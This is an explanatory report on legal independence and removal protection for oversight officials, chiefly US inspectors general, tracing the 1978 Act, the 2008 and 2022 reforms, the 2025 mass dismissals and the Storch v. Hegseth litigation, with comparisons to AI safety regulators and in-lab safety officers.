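# Statutory independence and removal protection for AI oversight officials

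## What does it take for a watchdog to be independent?

Statutory independence is the legal protection that lets an official examine an organisation, and report or act on problems there, without losing the job or the means to do it. Inspectors general, auditors general and the heads of regulatory agencies have it in varying degrees. In some industries the law also gives parts of it to safety staff inside companies. All of them are oversight officials, whether they are paid by the state or by the organisation they examine. The best-known part of statutory independence is removal protection, which limits when and how an official may be dismissed.

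The protections exist because oversight officials have to deliver bad news about people who often have power over them. Those people can dismiss the official, cut the office's budget, ignore its reports, or hand over records late and incomplete. Often they don't need to do anything, because knowing who decides on dismissal can be enough to make an official soften a finding. *Inspectors General* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government on behalf of Congress, gives the example of an acting inspector general who fears dismissal because managers may dislike an audit report, even though nobody has made a threat.

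### Four kinds of official

An inspector general audits and investigates the government agency they work in. The Inspector General Act of 1978 set up the modern system in the United States, in which the President appoints some inspectors general and agency heads appoint others. They can open investigations and issue subpoenas but cannot order the agency to change anything. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* attributes their influence mostly to publishing reports, directing the anger of Congress and the press at wrongdoers, and referring cases to law enforcement.

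An auditor general, or supreme audit institution (SAI), is separate from the ministries, audits spending across the whole government, and reports to the legislature. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), the standard that the world's national audit offices adopted for themselves in 2007 and later reissued, calls for an appointment and removal process independent of the executive. These auditors normally examine how a government carries out its policies rather than the merits of those policies. Their work usually results in a report, though some can also impose sanctions.

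A regulator oversees companies and, unlike most inspectors and auditors, can make binding rules and punish those who break them. Its head is usually appointed by politicians, not chosen by the companies. OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, found that the executive branch appointed the head of most of them. An AI safety regulator, meaning a public body with legal power to inspect, set rules for or restrict AI developers, would fit this description.

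The officer inside a company is the most exposed of the four. The company hires the officer, sets their pay and decides whether to promote them. The officer's powers come largely from company policy, plus whatever the industry's laws add. In AI, the equivalent is an in-lab officer, an employee of an AI company assigned to judge whether its models and conduct are safe enough. This officer may see far more than any regulator, and sooner, but works for the people whose decisions are in question.

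### The protections and the pressures they answer

Laws and professional standards offer a fairly stable set of protections, each aimed at a particular way of getting at the official.

| Protection | How it works | Pressure it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The official serves a set number of years | A new leader clearing out the old leader's appointees |
| For-cause removal | Dismissal only on grounds listed in law, typically inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding |
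| Notice-and-reasons rule | Dismissal on any ground, but only after advance notice and a written explanation, usually to the legislature | Quick and quiet dismissal |
| Outside appointment | Someone other than the overseen party chooses or confirms the official | The choice of a loyal or timid candidate |
| Dual reporting | Reports go to the head of the organisation and to an outside body | Burying a report |
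| Budget independence | The overseen party can neither set nor withhold the money | Starving the office |
| Access to information | The official has a legal right to see records | Concealment and selective disclosure |
| Limits on acting replacements | The law restricts who may fill a vacancy | Replacing a critic with an insider |
| Right to publish | The official decides what a report contains and when it appears | Editing, delay and suppression |

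For-cause removal is the strongest of the limits on dismissal, but it mostly deters dismissals rather than preventing them. The legal scholars Datla and Revesz (2013) explain the mechanism for US agencies in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*. Under at-will removal, the President may dismiss an official without needing a reason, but doing so still causes the President some political harm, so the President will act only when the benefit is greater. A for-cause clause increases that harm, because the President must publicly name a fault and a court may then examine the claim. The size of the increase is hard to tell, since as of 2013 the Supreme Court had never decided what "inefficiency" or "neglect of duty" means.

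A notice-and-reasons rule does not limit the grounds for dismissal. It delays the dismissal and creates a record, but its effect depends on whether the legislators who receive the notice care enough to respond. An obvious way to evade the rule is to leave the official in post and take away the work. GAO suggested that Congress extend the US rule to changes of status short of removal, such as placing an inspector general on administrative leave.

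What happens after a dismissal matters nearly as much as the dismissal. If the overseen party can fill the vacancy with one of its own managers, it gains a friendly watchdog and also access to the watchdog's files, including the names of employees who reported wrongdoing in confidence. GAO warned that such employees may stop coming forward if they doubt that an acting inspector general will keep their names from management colleagues. Most acting officials are not plants, and in a GAO survey most permanent inspectors general did not think them inherently less independent of mind. A majority did think that they looked less independent. One remedy appears in Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*: the legislature would confirm the first deputy as well as the chief, so that a confirmed person takes over automatically. (Lang is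 New York State's inspector general, so the proposals come in part from someone they would protect.)

Control over a watchdog's budget gives the party it oversees a slower way to put pressure on it. IDI's *What is SAI independence* defines a financially independent auditor as one that can ask parliament directly for funds and then spend them freely during the year. The usual advice for regulators is a multi-year budget, which Risk & Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black* recommends as protection against politicians' reactions to particular decisions. Yet 88% of the regulators in the OECD survey relied on annual allocations. Eichenthal and colleagues would go further and forbid punitive cuts by law, though it would often be hard to prove that a cut was punitive, especially in a year when every office loses money.

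The remaining protections concern the work itself. GAO's account of government auditing standards includes a ban on interference with an audit's scope and timing, and sole control by the audit office over hiring and dismissing its staff. Protecting an official from removal is not enough if someone else can dismiss the official's investigators. Publication rules can allow disagreement without giving anyone a veto. A US agency head, for example, may attach comments to an inspector general's semiannual report but may not alter it. Being ignored is the hardest problem to legislate against. INTOSAI's answer is follow-up reports from the auditor, to the legislature or the governing board, on whether anyone acted on the recommendations.

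No office has every feature on the list. INTOSAI concedes in its declaration that no national audit office meets all of its provisions. Datla and Revesz surveyed 81 US federal agencies for seven features of independence, including removal protection, fixed terms and control over the budget. Only 23 had explicit removal protection in their statutes, and they found no feature that every supposedly independent agency shared. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, had no such clause, though almost everyone treats it as independent. Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies lie along a spectrum, and that calling one "independent" settles very little about what the President may do to it.

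### Independent of whom?

An official may need protection from politicians, an industry or an employer, and a rule that protects against one may not protect against another.

American lawyers have mostly thought of independence as independence from politicians, above all the President. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow objected that Congress has often created independent agencies to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In a 2011 review of Barkow's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Gillian Metzger summarises her finding that limits on removal and requirements for bipartisan membership help against capture but are often not enough. Protecting a commissioner from dismissal by the President does not stop a company from influencing the commissioner with the prospect of a job. Barkow put more weight on guaranteed funding,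 required expertise, limits on moving between regulator and industry, and the agency's power to gather and release information on its own.

Making a regulator more independent in one way can even make it less independent in another. Datla and Revesz recount that by the 1960s, critics had concluded that the independent commissions were as prone to capture as ordinary agencies, and they proposed more control by the President. Similarly, a levy on the regulated companies would free a regulator from the annual budget round, but if the companies could shrink or withhold the levy, they would gain leverage over it. A regulator also cannot keep its distance from the industry, because it needs the industry's information and technical knowledge. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* attributes part of the risk of capture to that working relationship.

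Independence from an employer is a separate problem, because limits on the President's power of removal do not protect a company safety officer whose manager wants to rush out a product. Among public officials, inspectors general come closest to this situation because they work inside the agencies they investigate, so the rules that govern them are a useful model for companies. But an inspector general can turn to a legislature with its own powers and its own reasons to want the report. A company officer may have only the board of directors, whose members answer for the same company's success.

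A watchdog can also lose its independence without pressure from anyone. Laguarda (2021), in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*, notes that no statute defines "independence" and argues that inspectors general compromise theirs when they take on activities that parallel their agency's own programmes. In the extreme case, where auditors take on management responsibilities in the body they audit, GAO holds that no safeguard is enough. In-lab officers face the same problem when they help design a model's safety measures and later have to judge whether their own work is good enough.

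### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence means the protections written in law, while actual independence means an official's freedom from pressure in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reviews research on regulators and concludes that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence from politicians or industry.

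The Securities and Exchange Commission has a good deal of independence without the standard removal-protection clause. But Datla and Revesz cite earlier research which found that US commissioners with legal protection have generally resigned when a President asked them to, or left without contesting their removal, so their protection was not tested in court. Eichenthal and colleagues add that inspectors general have long relied on informal support as well as on statute, chiefly backing from both parties in Congress and favourable press coverage. They argue that both kinds of support have weakened.

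The gap between legal and actual independence is hard to measure, because nobody can count the reports that an official decided not to write. Researchers therefore use proxies. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) used data on the appointment of chief executives at Western European regulators as a proxy for actual independence from politics. This is a sensible choice, but it captures who gets the job better than how they behave in it.

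### The case for being able to dismiss a watchdog

An official whom nobody can remove is not accountable to anyone. In a democracy, voters elect a president or a parliament, the winners appoint officials, and the power to dismiss those officials makes them indirectly accountable to voters. Without that power, a lazy or vindictive official is as secure as a good one, and the public has no one to blame. In 1937 the Brownlow Report, a study of how the US executive branch should work, criticised the independent agencies as irresponsible and unaccountable. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), when it struck down two layers of for-cause protection between the President and the members of a board that oversees company auditors. The Court wrote that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability" (quoted in *Congressional Control of Agency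 Expertise*). The same principle came up in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a later case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

The objection is serious, but how serious depends on the official's powers. An inspector general who cannot be dismissed at will can embarrass an agency, but elected leaders still decide whether to act on the report. A regulator with the same protection can fine a company or forbid a product, so it matters much more that no one can overrule it. Inside a private company, the President's constitutional powers are not at issue, and the worry is the ordinary managerial one that the company may be unable to remove someone who does the job badly.

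Dismissal is also only one way of holding an official to account. For-cause rules still allow it for real misconduct. Fixed terms limit how long an official serves, audit offices review one another's work, and a duty to publish lets the public see the watchdog's reasoning as well as the agency's faults. The OECD's more recent survey of 149 regulators in 42 countries, analysed by Van Langen, Prieto and Danitz, scores independence and accountability separately, so a regulator can be strong on both or weak on both. None of this fully answers the objection, since a published report can show that an official has poor judgement without giving anyone the power to replace them.

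### Why the question arises for AI

Governments have begun to set up bodies that test AI models, and the companies that train the most capable, or "frontier", models employ people to judge whether they are safe to release. An AI safety regulator would face pressure from politicians and a rich industry, while an in-lab officer faces it from an employer. In April 2026 the Trump administration dropped Collin Burns as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, after the White House realised that Burns had worked for the AI company Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-lead of the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future AI systems under human control, and wrote publicly that safety at the company had taken a back seat to products.

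## What protections does the law give US inspectors general?

The law strongly protects the work of US inspectors general (IGs) but gives them little protection from dismissal. An agency head normally cannot stop an audit, rewrite a report or keep it from Congress. But the President can dismiss the IG of a Cabinet department for any reason, as long as Congress gets an explanation 30 days beforehand. Congress has tightened the rules on notice and explanation twice since 1978, but it has not limited the grounds for dismissal.

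The inspector general model grew out of problems at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators in the mid-1970s found widespread mismanagement and weak audit and investigation units. A House committee proposed putting those units under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and have no programmes to run. Congress created that post in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 set up twelve more like it. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, counts 70 inspectors general (IGs) as of July 2026. The Act governs 63 of them. The other seven, including the IGs for the CIA and for the intelligence agencies as a group, have their own statutes with many of the same rules.

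### Appointment and supervision

The Inspector General Act, now part of title 5 of the U.S. Code, requires the President to choose inspectors general (IGs) without regard to party, based solely on integrity and proven ability in a field such as auditing, law or investigations. The Senate must confirm each nominee. The President appoints the 33 IGs of Cabinet departments and larger agencies this way, along with the two in intelligence.

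Agency heads appoint the other 35 IGs, half of the total. Most of these work in smaller bodies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Smithsonian Institution, which Congress brought into the system in 1988. They must meet the same merit test, but they still owe their jobs to the organisations they examine. A general counsel of the GAO argued in 2009 that auditors are more independent the further they are from whoever appointed them. Others have worried that letting the President make more of these appointments would politicise the job.

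All the IGs belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress created in 2008 to train their staff, arrange for their offices to review one another and suggest candidates for vacant posts. One of its committees handles complaints against IGs.

An IG works under the "general supervision" of the agency head, or of the deputy if the head delegates the task, and nobody else in the agency may supervise the IG. Garvey (2021) notes in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* that some courts have called this supervision "nominal", although the Supreme Court still counts the agency head as the IG's supervisor and the IG as part of the agency. Neither the head nor the deputy may prevent the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one.

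Several smaller rules also protect IGs' independence. IGs hire their own staff and take legal advice from a lawyer who answers to them or to another IG, so the agency's lawyers cannot decide what an investigation may look into. The Act sets the pay of presidentially appointed IGs and bans cash bonuses for IGs generally, which removes an obvious way to reward a friendly IG. Congress strengthened IGs' right of access to records in 2016, after disputes over it. The agency also may not assign IGs programmes to run.

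Congress did make exceptions for departments that handle secrets. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may stop an audit, investigation or subpoena that needs information about any of these subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- criminal investigations by other parts of the department that relate to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

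The Secretary must first determine that stopping the work is necessary to preserve national security. The IG then has 30 days to tell the responsible committees of Congress that the Secretary has used the power, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give them the reasons. The last item on the list is broad, and no outsider has to approve the decision, so the main safeguard is that Congress will hear about it.

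The Attorney General has a similar power over the Justice Department's IG in matters listed in the U.S. Code, including undercover operations and the identity of confidential sources. The secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security also have a similar power over their departments' IGs. The Energy Secretary's power is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* allows the Secretary to deny the IG certain nuclear and intelligence material, but requires the Secretary to explain the decision to the IG in writing within seven days.

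### How a finding reaches Congress

IGs owe reports both to the agency head and to Congress, and the Act sets deadlines so that the agency head cannot sit on them. The routine channel is a semiannual report, which covers the six months to the end of March or September and moves in three steps laid down in the U.S. Code:

1. The IG delivers the report to the agency head by 30 April or 31 October.
2. The agency head sends it to the relevant committees of Congress within 30 days, adding any comments.
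3. The agency head makes it available to the public within 60 days of sending it to Congress.

At the slowest pace the law allows, a semiannual report covering October to March would reach Congress on 30 May and the public on 29 July. A problem the IG uncovered in October could be nearly ten months old by then. Individual reports come out faster because most IGs must post an audit online within three days of giving the agency head the final version. The semiannual report is more useful as an account of what the agency has done about earlier findings. It must identify old recommendations the agency has not carried out, with the savings they might have brought, and describe any retaliation against whistleblowers.

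The IG must also describe in the report every attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence, including through budget limits or slow access to records. The agency head must forward the report to Congress, even if it describes the head's own obstruction.

An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems in the agency's programmes must report them to the agency head immediately. The head then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress unaltered, with comments if the head wishes. People in the field call this report a seven-day letter. The IG decides whether a problem is serious enough to justify one, and the agency head has no right to withhold the letter over a disagreement.

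Both channels run through the agency head, which gives the agency a chance to respond and perhaps fix the problem before a hearing. But IGs also send recommendations for corrective action to both the agency and the congressional committees, and they can speak to legislators without asking permission. Garvey quotes June Gibbs Brown, a former health department IG, who told the Senate in 1998 that information "can and must go directly" from IGs to Congress. The Act does not let IGs publish classified material, but, with a narrow exception for tax records, it does not authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress.

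### From reasons to notice, 1978 to 2008

An early House version of the 1978 Act required the President to tell Congress the reasons for dismissing an IG. The Justice Department objected that even this would improperly restrict the President's power over executive officers. The House committee disagreed, but the House dropped the requirement and proposed instead that the head of the GAO investigate each dismissal. The Senate restored the duty to give reasons, and its version became law.

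The President could still dismiss an IG first and explain afterwards. The Senate committee wrote in its report on the bill that it expected some justification beyond a wish to be rid of an IG whose work embarrassed the executive. It left that expectation out of the bill itself because it thought an IG without a smooth working relationship with the agency head would achieve much less, and too much protection might turn the two into adversaries.

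The law's first test came on 20 January 1981, when Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs on the day of his inauguration. The leading Democrat and the leading Republican on the House committee that oversaw the IGs warned that the move could politicise the office. The dispute faded after Reagan renominated five of the dismissed IGs and Congress approved of his other choices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), the committee's chairman, L. H. Fountain, still thought that the dismissals had disrupted the offices and, much worse, led people to see IGs as ordinary political appointees who leave with each administration.

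For the next four decades, new presidents left sitting IGs in place, until Donald Trump dismissed a large group of them in January 2025. Keeping them was a custom, not a statutory requirement, and members of Congress maintained it by pressing each new administration to retain the IGs it inherited.

Congress did not require advance notice until 2008, when the Inspector General Reform Act obliged the President to send it the reasons for dismissing or transferring an inspector general (IG) at least 30 days beforehand. The delay was meant to allow discussion between Congress and the President. Legislators who thought a good IG was being removed for political reasons would have a month to argue, hold hearings or threaten other presidential business. Senators also hoped that this prospect would deter improper dismissals. But the Senate committee stated that the change did not alter the President's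 ultimate authority to remove IGs.

The House initially approved a bill that limited the grounds for dismissing an IG, but Congress enacted the notice rule without those limits. IGs had widely supported advance notice but disagreed about fixed terms with for-cause removal. One argument in a 2006 discussion that the GAO convened was that for-cause protection would relieve the immediate pressure on an IG but could also isolate the IG from the agency. Critics also feared that it would make a poor performer hard to remove.

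### What counts as a reason?

The 2008 law did not define "reasons", and the next President, Barack Obama, tested how little explanation it required. Gerald Walpin was the IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. In June 2009 a White House lawyer, Norman Eisen, told him to resign or be fired, according to Courthouse News. Walpin refused. Obama then wrote to the leaders of both houses that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in Walpin, and placed him on administrative leave for the 30-day notice period. Some senators objected that the letter was too vague. Eisen then sent them a fuller account, in which he claimed that Walpin had appeared "confused" and "disoriented".

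Walpin sued to get his job back, arguing that the President had given Congress an inadequate explanation and had in effect removed him without notice by putting him on leave immediately. He lost in the trial court and, in January 2011, in the federal appeals court in Washington. His case was harder to win because he had asked for mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a legal duty, which courts grant only to a person with a "clear and indisputable" right to it. The judges held that the Act imposed no "clear duty" to explain the reasons in greater detail, so one sentence about lost confidence satisfied what they called a "minimal statutory mandate". They also suggested that the leave was lawful, since the Act delayed an IG's removal but did not guarantee that the IG could keep working in the meantime.

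The ruling left very little of the deterrent Congress had hoped for. A president could take an IG off the job the same day, give a reason that could apply to any IG, and wait out the month. The ultimatum also suggests that a president could avoid giving reasons by pressing an IG to resign. The Act requires reasons only for a removal or transfer, so Congress would have no letter to dispute. The small number of formal dismissals since 1981 is therefore weak evidence that the notice rule worked, although Garvey thinks the rule arguably did discourage presidents from treating IGs as ordinary appointees.

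Donald Trump followed Obama's example in 2020. On 3 April he notified Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the IG for the intelligence agencies, and gave the same reason in nearly the same words (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In May he did the same to Steve Linick at the State Department. Garvey reports that presidents of both parties had by then combined a "lack of confidence" letter with immediate leave. A bipartisan group of senators replied that "an expression of lost confidence, without further explanation, is not sufficient", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, but the appeals court had already decided that it was sufficient.

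Trump also replaced two acting IGs that spring, and the Act did not appear to restrict that at all. On 7 April the IG of the Environmental Protection Agency took over from Glenn Fine, the acting IG at the Defense Department. On 15 May Howard Elliott became acting IG of the Transportation Department while still running its Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which put him in charge of the office that audited his own agency.

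### The 2022 law

The House responded to the dismissals by passing a bill that would have allowed removal only on listed grounds such as inefficiency, malfeasance or abuse of authority. The Securing Inspector General Independence Act, which became law instead in December 2022, restricted the methods that presidents had used since 2009 but did not limit the grounds for removal.

The law first addressed vague removal letters, and the President must now give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". If anyone has investigated the IG in connection with the removal, the letter must name the investigating body and include its findings if the inquiry is complete. A bare statement of lost confidence would be much harder to defend under this wording than it was in Walpin's case. The law does not specify what should happen if the reasons are detailed but false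 or bad.

The law also restricts placing IGs on leave. Only the President may place a presidentially appointed IG on leave, and the President must send Congress detailed reasons 15 days in advance. During the 30 days before a removal, the President may not place the IG on leave without specifically finding that the IG's presence in the workplace poses a threat, for example to other employees. Under these rules, Walpin and Linick would have been entitled to keep working through the notice period unless the President had made such a finding.

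The law also limits who can fill in when an IG's post is vacant. The first assistant, usually a deputy whom the IG has named in advance, automatically becomes acting IG. The President may instead choose a senior official with relevant skills from the staff of any IG's office, provided that person has worked in such an office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. The President must again give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons, and the current acting IG stays in charge during that time. Elliott's appointment would break these rules. The move at the Defense Department would still be possible after the 30 days' notice, because a sitting IG from another agency qualifies.

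This rule may not apply when an IG is fired. Its text covers an IG who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job and does not mention dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service treats it as covering a vacancy for any reason.

Finally, within 15 days of a removal, the acting IG must give Congress a list of the work the office had under way on the day of the removal. For each investigation, the list gives the type of offence, the start date, the part of the government concerned and whether the case is criminal, civil or administrative. Legislators can then see whether the IG was removed during an awkward inquiry, even if the President's letter does not mention it.

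The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* describes the law as making removal harder for the White House without barring it. In March 2024, Joe Biden became the first President to give notice of a removal under the law when he told Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board. His letter gave more detail than earlier removal letters had, describing a misconduct investigation that was still under way. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had long defended IGs, still called the explanation inadequate. In May, Biden gave notice that an official from the Interior Department's IG office would replace the acting IG at the Commerce Department, a kind of substitution the new rules allow.

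These cases suggest that the law can produce a better letter to Congress explaining an IG's removal when a President chooses to comply. They don't show that the law can prevent the removal, which it was not written to do. It relies on Congress to read the letter and challenge the President.

### Who has more protection?

No IG of a Cabinet department has ever had for-cause protection. Among all 70, only the IG of the Postal Service has it.

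| Inspector general | Who can dismiss | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and larger agencies (33) | President | Detailed reasons to both houses of Congress 30 days ahead |
| CIA and the intelligence community (2) | President | Reasons to the congressional intelligence committees 30 days ahead |
| Smaller agencies with a single head | Agency head | Detailed reasons to both houses 30 days ahead |
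| Smaller agencies with a board or commission | The board or commission | Written agreement of two-thirds of the members, plus the same notice |
| Postal Service | Postal governors and postal regulatory commissioners | Cause, such as neglect of duty, plus written agreement of seven of the nine governors and three commissioners |
| Capitol Police | Capitol Police Board | A unanimous vote for any reason, with written reasons to congressional committees |
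| Four other bodies in the legislative branch | Agency head | Written reasons to Congress, but no advance notice |

The Postal Service and Capitol Police IGs are also the only ones with fixed terms, of seven and five years respectively. The others serve indefinitely, so they never have to seek reappointment but have no guaranteed period in office.

IGs at some small commissions are, unexpectedly, better protected than the IG at the Defense Department. One person can dismiss the Defense Department's IG, while dismissing a commission's IG takes a two-thirds vote. The vote is a real obstacle when the members disagree, especially if they come from different parties, but less of one if the IG has annoyed all of them. The Postal Service rule is the hardest to satisfy, but it may be open to constitutional challenge. Garvey points out that the President can remove the postal governors themselves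 only for cause, which creates the double layer of protection that the Supreme Court rejected in *Free Enterprise Fund*.

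## What happened when those protections were tested in 2025 and 2026?

The law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general (IG), but this did not keep any IGs in office when Donald Trump ignored it. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, he dismissed about 17 IGs with immediate effect. Eight months later a federal judge found that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the IGs who had sued.

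### The dismissals

The IGs learned that they had lost their jobs from a two-sentence email. *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reproduces the text, which was identical for each recipient except for the agency's name. Sergio Gor, who ran the White House personnel office, wrote on Trump's behalf that "due to changing priorities" the recipient's position was terminated, "effective immediately", and thanked the recipient for their service. The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed.

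Trump said of the dismissed inspectors general, "They're not my people." He called the dismissals "a very common thing to do", although no president had removed inspectors general en masse since Ronald Reagan in 1981.

Published counts of the dismissals range from 17 to 19. The White House gave no official number at first, and *Trump uses mass firing to remove independent inspectors general* (Miller, Tucker and Weissert, 2025) relied on an email in which one of the dismissed inspectors general put it at "roughly 17". A White House official then confirmed 17 to The Washington Times (2025). The eighteenth case is the Treasury Department, where the inspector general post was already vacant. *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) explains that the White House sent an email removing Loren Sciurba, the deputy running the office, from a position that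 Sciurba did not hold even in an acting capacity. The office asked for clarification but received none, and Sciurba kept running the office. A report by Senate Democrats counted 19 by including a dismissal in February.

The best estimate is therefore that 17 IGs lost their posts that night. They included every IG then serving in a Cabinet department except those at Justice and Homeland Security. Cornett also argues from the Treasury mistake that if the White House did not know the post was empty, it is hard to believe it had a reason for dismissing whoever held it.

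Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump to demand the missing notice. They accepted that a president may remove IGs, but asked for enough facts to show a real concern about each one's ability to do the job. Trump had not replied when the court ruled in September.

The February dismissal was at USAID, the US foreign aid agency. On 10 February its IG, Paul Martin, published a notice on the effects of the administration's freeze on foreign aid. He warned that the agency had furloughed or placed on leave more than 90% of the staff in its humanitarian bureau, that $8.2 billion in committed aid remained unspent, and that the agency's checks on who received the money had weakened. Trump dismissed Martin the next day. Nobody has produced a document linking the two events, but staff in other IG offices connected them. One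 told Senate investigators that everyone "down to our entry level auditors" had noticed.

A similar sequence followed at the Department of Education, where René Rocque had become acting IG after Trump dismissed her boss. On 23 May 2025, Rocque told House committees that the department had spent six weeks denying and delaying her office's access to documents and staff for a review of the department's workforce cuts. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. In November, according to press reports that Pasternak cites, he removed Joe Allen, the acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, who was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating.

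The evidence of retaliation is weaker for the January group. American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* notes that some of those IGs had looked into companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of the President. The Defense Department's IG, for example, had opened a review in late 2024 of whether SpaceX was following rules for protecting state secrets. But dismissing 17 IGs at once would interrupt some awkward inquiries whatever the motive.

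### *Storch v. Hegseth*

Eight of the dismissed IGs, led by Robert Storch of the Defense Department, sued on 12 February 2025. They argued that the dismissals had no legal effect because Trump had given neither the advance notice nor the case-specific reasons the law required, though they did not dispute that a president could remove them. They asked for reinstatement, back pay and an order stopping the agencies from obstructing them.

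Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief two days later. In March she told the IGs to explain what irreparable harm they were suffering, since if she reinstated them they "might serve only 30 days" and spend that time on administrative leave. The prospect of serving only 30 days decided the case, though it is debatable whether they could have been kept on leave, given the 2022 limits on leave during the notice period.

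In her ruling of 24 September 2025, Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious," according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. But a court will order an official's reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not put right. Reyes held that losing 30 days of work did not qualify, Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports. Trump could send Congress a proper notice, wait 30 days and lawfully dismiss the same people again.

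The reasoning is hard to fault as an account of what the IGs had lost, but it leaves out most of the rule's purpose, because the 30-day period was meant to benefit Congress, which was not a plaintiff. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the IGs, but the test for irreparable harm concerns harm to the plaintiffs.

Reyes did not decide whether the IGs should get back pay or whether the notice rule is constitutional. She paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The two sides reported to her on 13 July 2026, and on 20 July she set a timetable for the steps before they could ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Each side had until 3 August to request a conference about its planned motion and until 10 August to answer the other, and the conference would be held in the week of 24 August. When the Clearinghouse last updated its record, on 22 July,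 the case was still open and the IGs had won no relief.

The eight fired inspectors general can still win money and a declaration that Trump broke the law. They are very unlikely to get their jobs back, because Judge Reyes treated their request as one for a permanent injunction and denied it. The Senate has also filled at least six of the eight posts. It had confirmed an inspector general for Veterans Affairs by the time of the ruling, and *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025* lists five more confirmed on 18 December, at Defense, Health and Human Services, Labor, Agriculture and the Small Business Administration.

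### Who replaced them?

By October 2025, more than 75% of the inspector general posts that the President fills were vacant. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* reports a peak of 39 vacancies and only nine nominations during the year.

Government Executive's *Most newly confirmed Trump inspectors general previously worked in his administration* (2026) reports that six of the first eight inspectors general (IGs) Trump appointed in his second term had held political or policy posts under him. In December, the Senate approved five IGs together, 53 to 43, along party lines. Cheryl Mason went from senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to IG of the same department within weeks. Christopher Fox made a similar move at the intelligence agencies, as did John Walk at the Agriculture Department. Anthony D'Esposito, the new IG at Labor, was a former Republican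 congressman.

In practice only the Senate enforces the Act's merit test for IGs, and a majority that supports the President has little reason to apply it strictly. A political background also does not determine how someone will behave in the job. The pattern of choosing nominees with such backgrounds may also have weakened. Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (2026) reported in May that at least two of the three latest nominees had worked in an IG's office.

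The administration also placed political appointees in jobs below the IG that do not need Senate confirmation. No other IG's office had employed such appointees since at least 2009, according to a report covered by Government Executive (2026). These appointees can see an office's files and attend its meetings without having answered senators' questions.

### Fewer audits and investigations

*Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the nonpartisan nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, updated in August, has the best data on how IGs' output changed. Partnership researchers Jaron León and Chris Piper counted the audit and investigative reports listed in the semiannual reports of Cabinet departments' IGs. They compared the first half of fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to March 2026) with the average for 2020 to 2024. For staffing, they used the federal personnel office's data.

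The average Cabinet inspector general's office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. By 31 May 2026, its staff was 19% smaller than in December 2024. The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest drops in investigative reports.

| IG's office | Staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Investigative reports, compared with 2020–2024 average |
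|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 31% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Education | 28% fewer | 54% fewer |
| Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | 25% fewer | 59% fewer |

Education also issued 66% fewer audit reports; the Partnership gives no such figure for the other two. In its fiscal 2027 budget documents, the Treasury Department reports that its IG's office completed 82 audit products in each of the three years to 2025, and sets targets of 70 for 2026 and 50 for 2027. The office still expects to finish every legally required audit on time, so the whole reduction would come from audits that the IG chooses to do.

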